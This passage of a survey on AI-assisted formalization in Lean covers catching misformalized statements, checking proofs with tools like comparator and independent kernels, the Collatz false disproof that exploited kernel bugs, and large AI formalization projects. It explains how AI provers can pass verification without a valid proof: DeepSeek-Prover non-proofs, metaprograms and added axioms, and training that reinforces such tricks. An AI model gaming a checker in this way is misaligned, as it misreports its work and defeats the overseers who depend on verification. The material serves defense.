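Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language wouldn't settle whether the paper is correct, because someone would still have to check the new text against both the Lean code and the original argument. Asking a model for a more literal translation may not work either, because the model may silently correct the errors the translation was meant to reveal. When Gui and colleagues changed a number or symbol in written proofs, for example from 2x = 14 to 2x = 16, the five models not built for translating proofs kept the change in only 6.3% of the clear cases on average. ProofBridge kept it in 41.8%.

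In a project to formalize Euclid's *Elements*, *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) measures how closely each formal proof follows the written one. A language model rates the formal proof on five points, including whether it covers the same steps, cites the same earlier results and makes the same assumptions.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue more generally that no AI can translate all mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number with some property, without showing that such a number exists. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation can therefore compile, and even support proofs about n, when no number has the property. Deciding in general whether such numbers exist is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm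 can solve. This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't measure how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics. A translator could also require a proof that n exists before continuing.

### The available checks

No automatic check covers every kind of misformalization, so careful projects combine several.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Program that looks for known traps | Unsafe arithmetic, some contradictory hypotheses | Wrong concepts, missing parts of the problem |
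| Attempts to prove and disprove the statement | False statements and suspiciously easy ones | True statements of similar difficulty that say something else |
| Test lemmas about new definitions | Definitions that give wrong results in known cases | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Proof of equivalence to a trusted statement | Differences from the trusted statement | Errors in the trusted statement |
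| Comparison by a language model | Differences that are visible in the text | Subtle differences, especially in definitions |
| Review by experts | All of the above, in principle | Whatever the reviewers overlook or have no time to read |

*Formal Conjectures* uses most of these checks. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution, and 36.4% of the statements are tests or basic facts about definitions. AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements. Most of the results that people then inspect are misformalizations rather than discoveries.

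A valid proof can leave the intended question open if the formal statement differs from it. Boris Alexeev used the prover Aristotle to prove this collection's statement of Erdős Problem 124. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say instead that the version Aristotle proved was weaker than the one Erdős had intended.

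*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) notes that searching for counterexamples can't catch a formal statement that is true but means something different from the original. It proposes testing which consequences follow from the formal statement and comparing them with those that should follow from the original.

In an equivalence check, a program tries to prove each of two statements from the other. The search has to be limited, because a program that can prove both statements independently can trivially show that each implies the other. But a limited search misses some real equivalences. In Feng and colleagues' test, one model expressed "infinitely many solutions" first as an infinite set and then as a function that assigns a different solution to each natural number, and the program couldn't prove them equivalent. The check also requires a trusted Lean statement for comparison, which a new theorem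 usually doesn't have.

Language models can compare a new statement directly with the original text, and they have improved at this. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Qiu and colleagues later tested models on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, including the definitions each statement depends on. With a short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol found 81% of the misformalizations, and 88% of its warnings were correct. With a more detailed prompt, it found 93%, but only 72% of its warnings were correct. These figures may be too high, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and people reviewed only the cases it was unsure about.

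A judge can also correctly flag a misformalization but explain it wrongly. With the detailed prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol identified 101 misformalizations, and its reasons matched the reference explanation in 92 of them. Filters that only accept or reject a whole statement help even less with repairs, because they don't identify the faulty part, as *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) points out. Developers also have to keep testing their judges. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites evidence that judges trained on the output of older autoformalizers become less accurate on newer ones.

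For well-known problems, the safest approach is to have experts write and review the statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that this has helped confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. This approach works only for questions people have already asked, so most new theorems need someone to review the statement after the proof is written.

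## Checking that an accepted proof is a proof

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean can appear to accept a proof that isn't valid. The kernel may contain an error, or the proof may have a hidden gap, add an axiom, or interfere with the programs around the kernel. Careful human authors rarely cause such problems by accident, but the risk is greater with a model that was rewarded in training for every proof that passed.

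### What a green build establishes

Lean's build tool, Lake, compiles every file in a project and reports any errors. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, a build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the blue check marks in the editor. Both mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This protects against unfinished proofs and unintentional bugs in tactics.

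A successful build doesn't rule out code that misleads the reader. Lean runs user-written tactics and commands, called metaprograms, while it compiles the file. A metaprogram can change notation, interfere with how Lean records theorems, or delete files. The Lean Language Reference therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This classification makes sense even if the model intends no harm, because if it stumbles on a loophole during training, the reward will reinforce using it.

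Even compiling a very large proof successfully is hard. In the Xena post, Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. He soon ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB.

### The checks in order

The first check is to search the code for `sorry`. It takes almost no time, but it misses a `sorry` in an imported file. It also misses a false axiom, as in this "proof" about even numbers:

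```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

axiom all_even (n : Nat) : IsEven n

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  all_even (a + b)
```

The file compiles. Lean warns that the proof never uses `h1` and `h2`, but not that it relies on an added axiom. The second check, `#print axioms even_plus_even`, lists `all_even`, which isn't one of the three standard axioms.

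The list can also include axioms with `_native` in their names. These appear when a tactic runs a long calculation as compiled code and Lean accepts the result without repeating the calculation in the kernel. Such results are usually correct, but anyone who relies on them also has to trust Lean's compiler.

The axioms a theorem depends on can change between Lean versions even when the written proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about remainders that depends on two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35 and on all three in Lean 4.36, because the newer version uses a different library proof for one step. Allowing all three standard axioms is therefore better than requiring an exact list.

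The third check confirms that the statement and its definitions are unchanged. If a model redefined `IsEven` using `a = b`, the theorem would look the same, and `#print axioms` would list no suspicious axioms.

This check should also confirm that the theorem exists. In May 2025, Lean users found that some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a bug in Lean 4.9. Lean printed no error but never added the theorem to its record of accepted theorems. Rute (2025) pointed out in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* that these non-proofs passed the editor, the build and even a replay of the stored proofs, because the replay had no theorem to reject. Anyone who tried to use the theorem or print its axioms would have noticed.

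The fourth check is to replay the proofs with lean4checker, a tool that reads the compiled files and sends their proofs through the kernel again in a new process. This catches metaprograms that add a theorem without having the kernel check it. However, the tool relies on the compiled files having a valid format, and a malicious file could already have compromised the computer during the build.

The last check uses a second kernel. The main independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If Lean's kernel has a bug, nanoda probably doesn't have the same one, so it should reject a false proof that exploits the bug.

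### How comparator combines the checks

Comparator performs all of these checks with two files. The person who sets the problem writes a challenge file, which contains the definitions and the statement with `sorry` as its proof:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by sorry
```

The model writes a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. It may add lemmas and import other results. A settings file names the theorem and the permitted axioms. The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

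1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports the resulting definitions and proofs to a plain format.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through others.

The version with `a = b` would fail at step 3, and the one with `all_even` at step 4. Metaprograms can run only in step 2, inside the sandbox, and the later steps take place outside it.

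The result still depends on the challenge file and its imports being trustworthy, the sandbox holding, and at least one of the kernels being right about the proof. Users also shouldn't compile the solution on the same machine beforehand, because compiling it could alter the challenge file. If the solver has to supply a definition, such as the answer to a competition problem, someone must check separately that the definition is a real answer.

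The Lean FRO developed comparator with feedback from the organizers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of contests in which people the organizers don't know submit AI systems. The lean-eval benchmark also uses comparator to judge submissions.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

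On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

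The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated data types. The old version of nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name in another kind of expression. In the disproof, the part that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Another user had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

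Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the kernel bug because the elaborator catches the error first, so the disproof used a metaprogram to send the faulty definition directly to the kernel. Comparator didn't help, since it relied on the same kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which announced the fix, advised anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

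Checking a proof with two kernels protects strongly against accidental errors, because both would have to accept the same false proof. It protects less against someone who can study both programs and combine a bug from each. Kernels can also share a bug. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design.

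### The bug hunt and the verified kernels

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda would have caught all of them, and exploiting any of them required a metaprogram.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem. Two of these bugs, including the Collatz bug, could also make comparator accept an invalid proof if it used only Lean's kernel. The other changes fixed lesser problems or added checks. The online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default.

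Programs other than the kernel can also fail. In September, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed the blue check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. Ilunga, of the security firm Trail of Bits, had used GPT-5.6 to review code and found a bug in Lean's runtime, the low-level code that supports running programs. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

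Testing is a weak defence against such bugs. As Carneiro argued in *Lean4Lean* (2024), soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, so nobody wrote a test. The alternative is to prove a checker correct. Carneiro has worked on such a proof for lean4lean for years, but his consistency proof did not yet cover the part with the Collatz bug. De Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

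*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO first had Claude build a checker that justified every step of a proof in set theory. It could handle a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. His next checker, con-leche, is faster. Instead of justifying each step, it relies on one general proof, which interprets Lean's types as sets and shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in that interpretation. Since `False` doesn't hold there, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. Claude wrote both con-leche and the general proof under Breitner's close supervision.

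De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced on October 15 that Lean 4.35 includes four extra kernels, one of which is con-leche. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all on a project. Con-leche's proof covers its algorithm but not the compiler and runtime needed to run it. To reduce the risk of a bug there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A runtime bug like Ilunga's is unlikely to affect both con-leche and con-ron.

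Lean's Kernel Arena compares these kernels with dozens of others on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The times are for checking all of Mathlib and are calculated from processor instruction counts.

| Kernel | Language | Verified | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | No | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | No | 97 | 148 | 16.0 min |
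| lean4lean | Lean | Partly | 97 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | 94 | 144 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes | 94 | 144 | 9.6 min |

None of the five kernels accepted an invalid proof. Con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the missing cases, while lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. A disagreement between kernels is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that a proof is invalid. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because some of the tests are for bugs that the developers have already fixed.

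When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

### The dispute over proof objects

All of this rechecking depends on Lean building every proof as a term, or proof object, which other programs can check later. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, considers this design choice a mistake. Isabelle and HOL Light don't need to keep a proof object. The languages they are written in let only the kernel's functions create values of the type "theorem", so any value of that type must have come from valid steps, and the system can discard those steps.

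In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published five days after the Collatz disproof, Paulson (2026) compares a stored proof to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the stored proof also failed as a backup. He says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Paulson also complains that the kernels of systems with proof objects do too much. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle constructs such types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake there may make a construction fail but can't get a false theorem accepted. He says this takes a lot of work. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

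De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson, but it defends proof terms while rejecting a proposal to restrict metaprograms. De Moura argues that an attacker could bypass any such restriction by writing compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel must therefore be able to reject a bad proof on its own, in a separate process, which requires a form of the proof that can be passed between processes.

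De Moura has the better argument for proofs by untrusted models. Comparator can run a model's code in a sandbox and check the proof elsewhere only because Lean produces a proof that can be exported. The August bugs also weaken Paulson's claim about second checkers, since nanoda would have rejected proofs that exploited the bugs. They don't fully refute it, because people found the bugs by searching for them rather than by seeing nanoda reject a proof in ordinary use.

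Paulson has a stronger case about the size of the kernel, which Lean's developers are now simplifying. Breitner thinks the theory behind the data types was always plausible and that the bugs came from complicated bookkeeping, but simpler rules would also reduce the bookkeeping. Paulson is also right that proof objects are a burden. The exported Mathlib is 5.9 GB. One recent Lean project has over 50 million lines, about 20 times as many as Mathlib, and de Moura concedes that the current method of checking proofs with external kernels doesn't scale to projects of that size.

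### False proofs in benchmark results

Kernel bugs are unlikely to have raised many benchmark scores. The ones from July and August 2026 required metaprograms, which an ordinary answer to a competition problem doesn't contain. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

Bugs in the software around the kernel have produced false results that no one intended. Examples include the non-proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the 12 false proofs that NanoProof's search program found through the REPL. The effect on DeepSeek's published scores was probably small. Rute thought the paper's results mostly held, with a few false examples, and called for a major correction rather than a retraction. Each false proof on the 244-problem MiniF2F test set changes the score by 0.4 percentage points. Misformalized statements had a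 much larger effect on some MiniF2F results.

Artificial Wasteland, a small personal website, audited its own 26 Lean files and found a similar pattern. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 descriptions on the site were stronger than the Lean statements, and two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean. The audit followed four questions from Buzzard's post: whether the statement matches, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet answered all four for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, although he had no reason to expect failures.

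Benchmark developers can automate most of this checking. *ProofGate* combines an axiom check with a search for banned tactics, an attempt to find counterexamples, and a score for how well the formal statement matches the original. Running comparator on every accepted proof is also practical for a benchmark with a few hundred problems.

### False acceptance during training

A false proof in a benchmark affects one problem, but in training it can change the model. Suppose one in every 10,000 of a model's proofs uses a trick that makes Lean accept any theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training sampled 8,192 proofs at each step, so the trick would have a 56% chance of appearing at least once in a given step.

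Training would then strongly reinforce the trick. If a proof that uses it is the only one accepted in a group of 32, the usual GRPO formula gives that proof an advantage of 5.57. A valid proof of a theorem that the model proves half the time gets 1.00. The trick would get its largest advantage on the hardest theorems and on false ones, where genuine attempts fail. Expert iteration has the same weakness, since it would train the next model on the false proofs.

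This could look like rapid progress from the outside. In the discussion of DeepSeek's bug, Kim Morrison warned that researchers who see a model mysteriously learn to use one result to prove many theorems should ask whether that makes mathematical sense before announcing it.

Comparator is too slow to check every proof during training. Xin and colleagues measured a median of 95.7 seconds per proof. At that rate, checking the 8,192 proofs from one training step one after another would take about 218 hours, and checking a random 1% would take a little over two hours. That sample would probably miss a trick that appears once in 10,000 proofs, but it would have a better than even chance of catching one that had spread to 1% of them.

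Checks that take less compute can run on every answer. The training program can confirm that the theorem exists and uses only standard axioms, and can reject answers that contain metaprograms. Developers can also mix in statements they know are false. If Lean accepts a proof of one of these, the checking process has a bug. Trying to both prove and disprove each statement, as AlphaProof does, provides a similar test, because Lean should never accept both.

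Developers also have to apply fixes. At least one 2026 project still trained its model with Lean 4.9, the version with the bug that DeepSeek's prover exploited. A team that can't upgrade can recheck its accepted proofs before adding them to the training data, to make sure Lean recorded each theorem.

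## Formalizing whole theories instead of single theorems

Mathlib contains the definitions a prover needs for most competition problems, but formalizing a textbook or a long research proof often requires definitions that Mathlib lacks, plus hundreds or thousands of lemmas about them. In 2026, teams of AI agents formalized several works of this kind. The agents had to choose the definitions and lemmas as well as find the proofs.

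### Definitions and plans

Changing an early definition in a library can break every proof that depends on its details. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences of rational numbers, but Asher and Pellegrino (2026) point out in *Lean Census* that only a few files use this construction. The rest rely on general properties of the real numbers, so someone could replace the construction without rewriting them.

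The software in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) plans a textbook's concepts before it writes any Lean, then writes the basic structures first and the theorems last.

People who run large Lean projects usually plan with a blueprint, a graph of the dependencies between definitions and theorems. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) tried this with two AI systems on Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. GPT-5 Pro wrote a proof outline in Lean with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and the prover Aristotle proved the lemmas it could. After GPT-5 Pro revised the outline, all but three lemmas had proofs.

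The remaining failures occurred because the statements used `deriv`, Mathlib's ordinary derivative, for functions that are differentiable only within an interval, which require `derivWithin`. A person corrected the statements and proved the last lemmas by hand. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the outline had not reliably fixed such problems, partly because Aristotle reported little more than which lemmas it had failed to prove.

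A blueprint can also expose a misformalization. In another project, Terence Tao noticed that the AI-written proof of one lemma didn't use any of the lemmas around it, and the lemma's statement turned out to be wrong.

### Dividing the work among agents

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, use a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019 to show how a plan divides the work. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. If you choose more than half of them, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, any 9 of the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube include one with at least two neighbours among the 9. The proof combines three lemmas:

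1. A certain matrix has 1 or −1 for each pair of neighbouring corners and 0 everywhere else. Half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
2. Deleting some rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix can lower its eigenvalues only by a limited amount. Here, deleting the corners that you didn't choose leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
3. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

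Different agents can prove these lemmas at the same time, while another agent derives the theorem from them.

The simplest way to share the work is for all the agents to edit one project, replacing each `sorry` with a proof. But agents editing the same files interfere with each other, and changing a file makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof changed. Large projects therefore merge changes one at a time, and Chen and colleagues report that the merge queue became the main bottleneck for large groups of agents.

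The public platform Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement once it is stored. A proof may import any statement on the platform, even one that nobody has proved yet. The platform checks the proof on the assumption that the imported statements are true, and marks the theorem as proved once all of those statements have proofs. An agent can therefore prove a lemma without compiling the theorem that uses it.

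Agents can also submit a disproof. In the project on Huang's theorem, one agent disproved a lemma that another agent's proof relied on. The second agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and this version completed that part of the proof.

### The large projects of 2026

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska solved the problem of how densely spheres can fill eight-dimensional space. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hariharan and Viazovska started to formalize the solution in March 2024. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026. By then people had worked on the project for almost two years, so the result doesn't show what Gauss could have done with the published proof alone.

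In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) used AI for the entire formalization of a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics with more than 500 pages. In one week, 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents wrote 130,000 lines of Lean with 5,900 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items). Meta's Atlas project, which *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes as formalizing mathematical texts at scale, contained 1.8 million lines when Asher and Pellegrino measured it.

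Formalizing the combinatorics textbook cost about $100,000 in computation, which Gloeckle and colleagues consider no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. A few months later, six agents on Prove2Me produced 151,000 lines from a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, using two subscriptions that cost $400 in total. The comparison exaggerates the savings because the price of a subscription doesn't depend on what the computation costs. The books and models also differed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of their platform from that of better models.

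Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem between August 7 and 17, 2026. The proof follows a simplified version of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric type of function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist.

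Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a system based on Prove2Me, whose creator, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic. Dozens of agents produced about six billion tokens. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. However, the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects on the theorem.

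Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* follows the run day by day. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On day 11, a false lemma passed one agent's review, but another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. On day 9, the agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof by 12:54 p.m.

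The agents' time estimates were often far too high. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems as a single project outside the platform. Comparator and the independent kernel nanoda both accepted the result.

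The classification of finite simple groups was larger still, with an original proof of about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, according to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, eight of whom worked on the mathematics, and publish the blueprint that the agents started from. People therefore seem to have had a larger role in this project than in Anthropic's.

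The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing hypotheses, but in 34 places Axiom had to resolve a more important difference from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Axiom proved in a different way.

On November 4, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version of the standard online reference on algebraic geometry. Axiom intends it to be a library that other projects can import, and links each declaration to the matching passage in the original.

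| Project | Original material | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (Meta) | over 500 pages | 1 week | 130,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Wiles's 129 pages and the results they rely on | 11 days | 13 million |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | about 15,000 pages | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Stacks Project (Axiom) | about 7,500 pages | not given | 16 million |

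### Why line counts and compilation are poor measures

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over five times as many lines as Mathlib, but much of the text is boilerplate or duplicated. When Anthropic asked Claude afterward what might keep the proof out of Mathlib, Claude counted 31% of the text as generated preambles that keep each proof's settings fixed. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, which made the work easy to divide but caused this repetition.

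Successful compilation shows that the proofs are valid, but not how hard the code will be to maintain. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 cores. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

*From Solvers to Research* recommends judging benchmark theorems, tasks in an existing repository and complete formalization projects as different kinds of achievement. In repository-level tests, such as Mistral's FLTEval, new code has to work with the project's other files and follow its conventions, which a benchmark of isolated theorems doesn't test. For larger projects, the survey recommends also reporting the resources used, every human intervention and the history of reviews.

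Asher and Pellegrino instead measure how a library's code is organized. One of their measures counts inline claims, facts that an author proves with `have` or `suffices` inside a longer proof. The steps `h1` and `h2` in the earlier proof that ab ≤ 1 are examples. No other theorem can cite them, so an author who needs the same fact elsewhere has to prove it again. The other measures are as follows:

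- Text used once is the share of the code in declarations that exactly one other declaration in the library uses.
- Instances tell Lean that an object belongs to a general class. For example, once an instance records that the integers form a ring, every theorem about rings applies to them.
- Private declarations can't be used in other files.
- Explicit arguments are those a user has to supply when citing a theorem. The earlier theorem `even_plus_even` has four, so a user has to write `even_plus_even a b h1 h2`. Mathlib would normally let Lean infer `a` and `b`, which shortens this to `even_plus_even h1 h2`.

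| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Instances | Private | Theorems with 3+ explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs | People | 0.89 | not given | 6.4% | 3.3% | 19% |
| CSLib (computer science) | People | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
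| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |

The archive helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of a library's purpose. Its human authors also wrote many inline claims, probably because they wanted to prove particular theorems rather than build a library. But the archive is close to Mathlib in its use of private declarations and explicit arguments, so purpose doesn't explain why the AI-written libraries differ on those measures. CSLib and CSLib Frontier cover the same subject, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the large gap between them.

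The evidence has limits. Asher and Pellegrino compared only six libraries with Mathlib, calculated several dozen statistics and chose the ones that best illustrated the differences. People have also reorganized Mathlib for years, while the AI-written libraries are new. Nobody has yet tested whether improving a library improves these statistics.

### What Mathlib would accept

A program can easily check some of Mathlib's rules, such as the limit of 100 characters per line. Others require judgment, for example about whether a theorem is general enough or whether the library already has an equivalent result.

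*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that AI-written lemmas can meet these standards. The project looked for "folklore" lemmas, small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib lacks. One language model read a Mathlib file and proposed missing lemmas, and another discarded those that seemed false. A third stage used Lean's error messages to fix statements that didn't compile, and a fourth tried to prove the lemmas.

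The result was 4,028 statements that compiled, 1,506 of them with proofs that Lean accepted. Mathlib's maintainers have merged a small selection of these lemmas. This shows that some AI-written lemmas can meet Mathlib's standard, but not what share of the 1,506 would. Compilation doesn't show this either, because Lean also accepts a second version of a known result.

The gap is much wider for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Over 900 of its files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, while Mathlib has only two files that long. About 11,700 files set their own limits on computation, some of them 2,000 times Lean's default. Anthropic also published the code without comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

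Software could fix many of these problems, but the lack of generality would take more work. The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the cases they needed. This was a sensible way to reach the goal and doesn't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem. But Mathlib is meant to contain each theorem once, in its general form.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues that AI is weaker at writing libraries than proofs because a library's quality depends on "global" judgments. An agent can shorten a proof or turn one of its steps into a separate lemma by looking at a small part of the code, and Lean can check the result. To choose a good definition, the agent has to consider the rest of the library and what people may want to prove later. The rewards used to train provers don't measure how well it makes that choice.

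Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London takes the alternative approach. It is funded until September 2029 to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and for now it assumes some results from the 1980s. People review every change, and the general parts move into Mathlib as the work proceeds. Buzzard told Anthropic that its proof shows AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". The proof's later theorems rely on thousands of earlier ones, which supports his claim. But it is less clear that other projects could build on code that needs so many repairs after a Lean update.

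Mathlib also has too few reviewers, and by mid-2026 it had over 2,600 open proposals. Contributors must understand everything in the AI-written code they submit. Claude suggested that people could use the AI-written files as a reference and write proper Mathlib versions of their most useful parts, such as the theory of modular curves.

### How AI-written libraries affect training and testing

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a reusable library without relying on Mathlib's reviewers. People write and review roadmaps of what to formalize, and AI agents write all the code. Other agents review the code against rules that people wrote, looking for misformalizations, duplicated results and theorems that are too narrow. The project follows Mathlib's design decisions and regularly updates to the latest version of Mathlib. It won't submit its code to Mathlib, although Mathlib's contributors may adapt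 it.

Asher and Pellegrino counted 6.5 million lines in Tau Ceti, nearly three times as many as in Mathlib. By their measurements, Tau Ceti is closer to human-written libraries than Atlas is. Its plans and reviews may be the reason, although Asher and Pellegrino didn't test this.

Such a library could give provers more Lean proofs to train on and more theorems to cite. When a routine lemma is missing, a model has to derive it in the middle of a longer proof, which Liu and colleagues say makes failure more likely. Tau Ceti also contains definitions that Mathlib lacks, so people can use it to state more advanced problems, as Axiom did for the classification of finite simple groups.

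The main risk in training is that new models will learn the habits of older ones, such as long proofs full of facts that nobody can reuse. One prover did 2% better after training on shortened proofs, which suggests that style has a small effect. Errors in definitions may matter more, because a model could learn to misuse a concept from hundreds of valid proofs. There seems to be no published comparison of the same model trained with and without Tau Ceti, so nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Developers can reduce the risks by removing duplicates, shortening proofs and leaving out material whose definitions nobody has checked.

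Tau Ceti is more certain to cause a problem for testing, because it aims to cover the standard theorems that graduate students know, and many benchmark problems come from the same material. As with lean-eval's published solutions, models can train on Tau Ceti's proofs, and provers may be able to import them. Benchmark developers therefore have to specify which libraries and versions a prover may use, as they already do for Mathlib.

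## Testing whether provers cope with unfamiliar definitions and wording

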